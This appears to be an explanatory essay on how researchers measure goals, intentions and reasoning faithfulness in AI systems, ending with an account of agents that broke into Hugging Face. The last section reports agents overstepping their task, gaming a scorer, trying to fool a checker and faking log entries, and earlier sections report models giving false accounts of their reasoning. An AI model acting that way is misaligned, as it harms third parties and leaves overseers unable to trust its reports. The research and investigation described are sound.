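U(d) is the value of the option, here 1 for the side with the cheese and −1 for the other side. β measures how closely the choices follow these values. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more often it goes to the cheese. With n options, the score is

the average of ln q(d) − ln(1/n) over the mouse's choices, for whichever β makes this highest

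Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β is ln 3, or about 1.10, because q is then 3 / (3 + 1/3), or 0.9, for the side with the cheese. The average of ln q is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325, and ln(1/2) is −0.693, so

score = −0.325 − (−0.693) ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the mouse makes several choices, their scores add up.

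The score measures how strongly the mouse's choices support the idea that it is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. If it goes to the cheese 18 times out of 20, that result is about 1,600 times more likely if the mouse is pursuing the goal than if it is moving at random.

But a mouse that goes to the cheese only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. The score therefore can't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not tell a rational smoker from a perverse one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that they could assign a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

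The choice of candidate goals matters too. If a program always responds to the same input in the same way, the goal of giving those responses predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in scoring a language model against the text it produces. They also tested simulated agents that behaved optimally on a small grid, and widened the target from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the target fell, since hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted each agent's moves, the score stayed high. Each agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a goal that covered only the squares it headed for predicted its moves better than its actual goal did.

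### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A mouse that can't tell where the cheese is will score close to 0 however much it wants cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability to reach it. They compare its result with the result it would get if it used its abilities fully:

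goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model had three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained random error. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model would average 17 if it fully used its ability to measure, but its towers actually average 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

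Everitt and colleagues also estimated what each model could do by asking it to measure a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random distractions or with actions that went wrong.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling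 a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A model can do a task badly and still get a high score. No model was perfect at building two even towers when actions sometimes went wrong, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. The models also ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

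Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so their results don't show what other goal it might be pursuing. If developers trained a model to give short answers, for example, it could be pursuing brevity effectively when it measures each block only once. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because these models often made up the simulation's responses. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

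Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text version of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it got the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves in this version, and 75 per cent of them were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who measured only its pursuit of the stated goal would count these moves as mistakes and could miss that most of them were towards the key.

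### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rats that pressed less once food came whether or not they pressed would meet this definition.

Suppose two programs each steer a simulated mouse with left and right buttons, and both get it to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. Somebody then swaps the wires, so that the left button moves the mouse to the right, and gives both programs time to learn about the change. Program A starts pressing the opposite button and again succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Program B keeps pressing the button on the same side as the cheese, so it now succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, only A is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues' score stays at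 0.37 for both programs after the swap, because B now misses the cheese as reliably as A finds it.

The result depends on what counts as adapting. If B's developers would notice the problem and retrain B, the combined system of B and its developers adapts, although B alone does not. MacDermott and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues' method also requires someone to label which variables describe mechanisms, and that it classifies a system as an agent or not, without measuring its degree of agency.

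Interventions like this can also distinguish what an agent intends from the side effects of its actions. Suppose a bell rings whenever the mouse reaches the cheese. The goal of ringing the bell predicts the mouse's choices as well as the goal of getting cheese, so it also scores 0.37. An experimenter can find out which goal the mouse is pursuing by removing either the bell or the cheese. The table assumes that moving takes some effort, so a mouse with nothing to gain stays where it is.

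| Change to the maze | If the goal is the cheese | If the goal is the bell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes | Goes |
| Bell no longer rings | Goes | Stays |
| Cheese removed, bell still rings | Stays | Goes |

If the mouse still goes when the bell won't ring, but stays put when there is no cheese, ringing the bell was a side effect. If the mouse has to push open a door on the way, it does intend to open the door, because it would stop pushing if pushing no longer opened it. But it would also leave the door alone if there were no cheese, so opening the door is only a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some earlier event, the score for the earlier event is at least as high as the score for the outcome. A high score for opening the door would therefore not show that the mouse cares about doors for their own sake.

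The distinction matters when deciding who is responsible for harm, as in the case of Anscombe's pumper. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of agency and intention that investigators could use to help make this decision after an autonomous system has caused harm.

### Reading activations

Experimenters can't always change an agent's surroundings, and a system might behave well only because it is being tested. Some researchers therefore look at a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict something about the network from those numbers.

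Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call behaviour goal-directed if it is more likely to come from pursuing rewards than from choosing at random. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the behaviour came from pursuing rewards, and both origins were equally likely beforehand, its goal-directedness score is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. They first tested this measure on small, randomly generated decision problems with ten states. The most useful clue was whether the agent stayed in the same state, which it did less often when its behaviour was goal-directed.

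Their definition also treats behaviour as more goal-directed if it serves sparse rewards, meaning that only a few states or actions earn anything. An agent has to look further ahead to reach such rewards. To test an analogous distinction in language models, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and others from their errors on only one or ten random tokens in each text. A probe learned to tell these two groups apart by their activations. It also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems by whether they had learned from one token, ten tokens or all of them.

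This probe detects traces of how much text each copy of the model learned from. All the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text, so the probe does not identify which goal a model has. Inferring how far ahead a model plans or what it is trying to achieve would require much more evidence.

Arghal and colleagues came closer to measuring a specific goal. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before it started to reason. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps away, even on grids of 15 by 15 squares. Another probe used activations recorded after the reasoning and predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

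Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the reconstructed grid could explain the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate map, in which case counting its wrong moves underestimates how goal-directed it was. However, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, about 87 per cent of moves fitted the real grid, compared with 83 per cent for the reconstructed one, which is surprising if the reconstruction shows what the model believed. They suggest that choosing a single most likely square discards the model's uncertainty. The fit did improve when they allowed several candidate squares, but having more squares also makes a move easier to match.

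### Why a successful probe may miss the cause

A probe that finds the goal's location in a network's activations doesn't show what causes the behaviour, because activations can contain information that the network never uses. Soon's predictions from brain scans have the same limitation. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from scattered clues. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, a simple linear probe was right about only 39 per cent of squares, while a more complex probe was right about 76 per cent in the same setting. They interpret this as a sign that the network stores the map in a complex form, but the complex probe may also have computed part of the map itself.

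Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing it. In a technique called activation patching, they run the network on two grids with the goal in different places, copy activations from one run into the other, and see whether the moves change. If the network heads for the goal's location in the other grid, the copied activations help to cause its moves. Arghal and colleagues cite a success of this kind with a network trained on the board game Othello, where other researchers found a representation of the board that affected the network's predictions.

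Preliminary tests on GPT-OSS-20B gave mostly negative results. The model's moves did not change when the researchers altered a single layer at the text positions where the probes had decoded the map. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer, either at the description of the grid or immediately before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the description is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. It confirms that the model uses the description, which was already clear from its success at the task, but does not show where or how the network represents the goal.

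The network may still use the information even if patching it doesn't change behaviour, because there may be copies elsewhere in the network. Large changes to the activations might also change behaviour by disrupting the network in some other way. A researcher would have to rule this out, for example by checking that the model heads for the new location and doesn't just move differently.

Even a perfect result would leave open whether the model aims to reach the goal square. The square's location is a fact about the grid, so a representation of it is more like a belief than an aim. A model trying to avoid the square would need to represent its location just as accurately. To identify the aim, researchers would have to find and change whatever makes the model approach the square instead of avoiding it.

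### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or internal states. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections to behavioural measures use odd versions of the mouse's maze. In one, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other and searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, with the same result. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that their score is 0 whenever the mouse can't affect the outcome, and that a low score means there is little evidence of goals, not that there are none. An experimenter who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can test this by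 putting some in the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious worry is how to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. Each extra detail defines a slightly different goal, and the same behaviour can fit many of them. Experiments such as offering the mouse a different cheese can settle some of these questions, but nobody can test every detail. The same limit applies to people, but a neighbour can still establish that a woman is going to the gym without knowing whether any gym would do.

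They also object that the measures assume one agent in a world that does not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. A researcher can avoid this by holding one mouse's behaviour fixed and scoring the other against it, but the score may no longer apply once the first mouse learns. This limits the measures' usefulness for programs that interact with people and with each other.

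Rajcic and Søgaard object that a probe that works on one system may fail on another, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. An agent's goal may also depend partly on its surroundings. In a maze where cheese is the only yellow thing, a mouse that searches for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese at all. The differences between systems limit how far researchers can generalise from one network, but they can still train a separate probe for each. The role of surroundings is a reason to combine probes with experiments. If the mouse also runs to a yellow sponge, "something yellow" describes its goal better than "cheese".

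Rajcic and Søgaard support their case with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Probes trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. Weights are the fixed numbers that a network acquires in training, whereas Xu and Rivera's and Arghal and colleagues' probes used activations. Raw weights are especially hard to probe because two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order. The networks also only sorted points into groups and had no outcome to pursue. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against probing for goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe could explain the failure.

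Their conclusion is partly right. The score of 0.37 depends on the researchers' decision to ask about cheese and on their model of how a cheese-seeking mouse behaves, but anyone who repeats the calculation with the same choices will get the same number. Whether program A changes buttons after the wires are swapped doesn't depend on who is watching either. Arghal and colleagues mention a stronger theoretical result, that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal if the agent always acts optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments. Language models don't meet these conditions, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of rationality, as in the smoker's case.

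Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how they behave than try to define or detect particular goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But they want to look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, and to judge persistence an observer has to decide what the system is persisting at. They would also accept existing measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues could accept those terms, since they describe their own score as a measure of evidence that depends on the chosen variables.

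## Whether an AI system's stated intentions and reasoning cause what it does

Researchers can ask a language model, but not a simulated mouse, what it is trying to do. Its answers raise the same questions as a person's: whether the intentions it states predict its behaviour, whether they cause it, and whether its explanations of that behaviour are accurate.

Models differ from people in ways that affect all of these questions. The woman's statement that she is going to the gym is clearly different from her going, but a model that only holds conversations produces text both when it states an intention and when it acts on it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an experimenter can rewrite the reasoning halfway through and let the model continue from the new version. Psychologists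 can't edit the woman's plan for Monday in this way, so they have to rely on persuasion to change it.

### Whether models choose what they say they value

Most studies of whether models do what they say examine values rather than plans. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values six models stated with the actions they chose in a range of cultural and social settings. The match was poor, and varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

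Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and achievement. They also gave the models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each question had four options, each expressing a different value. The correlation between how highly the models rated the values and how often they chose the matching options was .32. For 47 people who answered the questionnaire and a sample of the questions, it was .41.

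Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people. Neither figure is comparable with the correlations between human intentions and behaviour, which compare people with stronger and weaker intentions to do the same thing. A value is also vaguer than an intention, since someone can care a great deal about security and still leave a safe job. But when the researchers told four of the models to pick the option that expressed a particular value, the models chose correctly 89 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply confused about which option went with which value.

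The questionnaire may be the weaker of the two measures. Rewording the instructions changed the models' ratings more than it changed their choices. The ratings also differed more between models, while all ten made almost identical choices, with correlations of .99 or higher between every pair. The questionnaire is therefore almost useless for predicting how one model's choices would differ from another's.

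Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models about particular situations instead, which should make a match easier. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then wrote the advice, and other models judged which values the advice encouraged. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored .45, while random labels would score about .30. Its score fell to .42 when it had to reason in four steps first. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, reasoning also lowered the scores of two other models but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from .48 to .50.

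Advice that left a value out counted as neutral, so if a model's stated aim was to encourage six values and its advice covered two of them, it lost marks for the other four. These scores therefore don't mean that the advice went against the stated values. The judging models also made mistakes, and disagreed with human annotators more than the annotators disagreed with each other.

Both experiments compare one kind of statement with another, since the advice and the multiple-choice answers are also text. In the block-building task, Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should take extra measurements and then didn't, which is a closer parallel to the intention–behaviour gap. Psychologists have counted how many people intend to exercise and don't, but nobody seems to have measured how often models fail in this way.

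### What happens when researchers edit the reasoning

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are left in 3 boxes of 12 after someone takes 5. It writes "3 × 12 = 36". An experimenter changes 36 to 46, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers 41, the written step affected the answer. If it answers 31, it either corrected the mistake or never relied on that step. Only the reasoning has changed, so the experiment measures P(answer | do(reasoning)), the probability of an answer when the experimenter sets the reasoning.

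Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or removing steps to see whether a model needed them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step and made the model continue from it, as in the pencil example. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google.

| Type of question | Correct answers without interference | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
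|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy mathematics questions, the model usually reached the right answer as if the corrupted step weren't there, and it pointed out the error only 1.6 per cent of the time. On harder questions, it often followed the mistake. When the researchers changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, about 16 times the rate for school mathematics, so the difference wasn't just due to the kind of text they had corrupted.

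Jia and Mu used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On hard multiple-choice puzzles, some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which any disturbance might have changed. Words from the corrupted step reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which suggests the model was following that step. But selecting questions this way may still exaggerate the difference between easy and hard questions.

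*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that avoids this selection by scoring every attempt, right or wrong. In one condition, the researchers change a value in the middle of a calculation, and a program works out what the answer should now be. In another, they make a placebo edit that doesn't change the meaning. If the placebo also changed the answers, the model might be reacting to the text being edited rather than to its new meaning.

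A model may also need only part of its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 per cent. The researchers call the steps after the jump "epiphenomenal" because they seem to have no effect on the answer, even when the model appears to be checking its work.

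To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers before the jump, 61 per cent of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95 per cent when they altered numbers after it. But when they altered half of the later numbers, only 72 per cent of the answers stayed the same, so the later steps can affect the answer and are not epiphenomenal in the philosophers' sense.

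The comparison was also uneven. When the researchers corrupted the early reasoning, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to find the mistake. When they changed the later reasoning, they left the early part intact. Later reasoning that checks the early part and finds no error will leave the answer as it was, but it could have changed the answer if there had been an error. A fairer test would put an error in the early reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether it corrects the error.

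*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, across nine models, an answer often forms internally at a different point from where the text states it. Most commonly, the model goes on reasoning after its answer has settled. This is rather like Libet's finding that brain activity precedes the reported decision to move, and it supports equally limited conclusions. Stating an answer late doesn't show that the earlier reasoning had no effect, and Scalena and colleagues' results suggest that such reasoning often does have one. But they studied only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident of its answer, so their results can't show how often models write reasoning they don't need.

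Most of these experiments used small models whose reasoning anyone can read, and the most capable commercial systems may behave differently. In the models tested, the causal role of written reasoning is better established than that of a person's proximal intention, because changing the text changes the answer, at least when the question is hard.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out other things that affected it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. On this definition, faithful reasoning can be wrong, because it may accurately reflect a false belief that the model relied on.

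Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with models trained to reason. According to Jia and Mu, these models mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. The result resembles that of the stocking experiment, in which shoppers denied that position had influenced them. It also raises a similar difficulty, because a model that gives the hinted answer may sometimes have reached it without the hint.

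Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested a much more noticeable influence. They asked three models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. For each list, the models included one particular entry, in this case Albert Einstein, more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning with an instruction to leave that entry out. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name, while others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

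| Model | Still listed the entry (extreme / plausible reason) | Admitted the planted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The planted sentences clearly changed the lists. In their explanations, the models seldom gave the extreme reason and often gave a different one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. These explanations resemble those of people who gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had not chosen. But at least some of the models, unlike those people, had a record of their choice to consult. One model replied that its "private" reasoning had contained an irrational instruction to avoid Einstein.

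The last column may understate how often the models admitted the planted reason when they left Einstein out. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every list written after they had planted a sentence, so the figures apparently include lists that still contained Einstein and had no omission to explain. If DeepSeek-R1 never admitted the planted reason for those lists, it admitted the plausible reason for up to 63 per cent of the lists that had changed. For the extreme reason, the same correction raises the figure only from 5 to 7 per cent.

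The difference between plausible and extreme reasons suggests that the models' explanations depended on both what had influenced them and what was acceptable to say. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, which could discourage a model from repeating such a sentence even when it would honestly explain the model's behaviour. Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns associated with deception and flattery were strong when the models gave false explanations. These patterns could accompany the explanations without causing them, so they are weak evidence that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

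Where the instruction appeared also mattered. In a small case study, when the researchers put it in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted it to leave someone out. When they put it in the reasoning, the model wrote "I should avoid" that person. The model wrote about the instruction as its own because of where it appeared, much as Wegner thought people feel responsible for an act because a matching thought came just before it.

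### Whether models can report their internal states

A model's activations can also contain information that never appears in its reasoning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect such information. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The concept was absent from the text, so the model must have drawn on its internal state when it succeeded. But detecting a planted concept is a different task from explaining a decision.

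In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic measured how each activation pattern tends to affect a model's later output across many contexts. They used this to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", in the words of MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). They argue that the patterns for these concepts work like the shared workspace that Bernard Baars proposed for the human mind. On this view, only a small part of the model's processing is available for report and deliberate reasoning.

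If this is right, a model's statements about itself could have a basis in its activations, but only for part of what it does. The method picks out patterns by their effect on output, so we should expect them to influence what the model writes. That doesn't show they caused the choice the model is explaining. A model could be ready to write that it left Einstein out for variety when something else caused the omission. The measurements are also averages over many contexts, while an explanation concerns a single one.

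In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss how the finding relates to their own workspace theory of consciousness. They exchanged comments with Lindsey while the Anthropic researchers were revising their report, partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions. Their commentary is therefore informed criticism, but not an independent replication of the experiments.

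### When speaking and acting are hard to tell apart

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the beliefs and goals of language models are harder to work out than those of animals. Like Dennett, they attribute beliefs and desires together to predict behaviour. Researchers can be fairly sure that an animal wants food and safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. They are usually unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of a language model.

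Actions often help to show whether a person means what they say. A man who says that the ice on a lake is safe, but walks all the way round the lake, probably doesn't believe it. If a chatbot writes in one conversation that the ice is safe and in another that it is dangerous, there is no such action to show which it believes, and neither statement is better evidence than the other. The chatbot may not have lied in either conversation, because the wording of a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, and a model may also treat a prompt as an invitation to play a character.

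The argument applies mainly to models that only converse, and Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that can do more. A command to delete a file is text, but it also removes the file, so it can contradict an earlier promise to keep it. This reduces the problem, but an action may still have several explanations. They compare this to a dog that whines as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely.

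### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software weaknesses. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how OpenAI scored their work, rather than the answers to their tasks.

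The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When required to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Most agents therefore expressed both interests, so the conclusion depends on which mattered more. The investigators often found the two hard to separate, because an agent could seek other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

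The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors elsewhere in the investigation and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 per cent of the agents involved were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out.

Even a perfect classification would show only what the agents wrote about their motives. Many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small tests. But the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning and wrote openly about cheating, so it is less likely that they wrote the reasoning to mislead a reader. The reasoning could still leave out something that influenced them, as in the experiments with hints.

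The agents' behaviour is better evidence for the investigators' conclusion than GPT-5.6 Sol's count of motives, and doesn't depend on that count. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a code, and within hours the agents had found a way to work out the codes without doing the tasks. If they had only wanted the right answer, they could have stopped there. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way, and hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution.

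The agents were presumably interested in the scorer because they wanted a passing score, but that can't have been every agent's only goal, since some knowingly risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The agents' ethical statements were a poor guide to what they would do. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. However, one refused to take part, and another gave up a plan to email a dataset's owner when a fellow agent objected.

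A better test would be to run the agents again in a sealed copy of the same situation, but with a full description of the scorer. Agents that had wanted to understand the scorer should lose interest in Hugging Face, while those looking for solutions should still try to get in. The investigators could not run this test because they had no way to query the internal OpenAI model that most of the agents ran on. Their conclusion about the scorer is probably right, but the 60 to 30 split deserves little weight.
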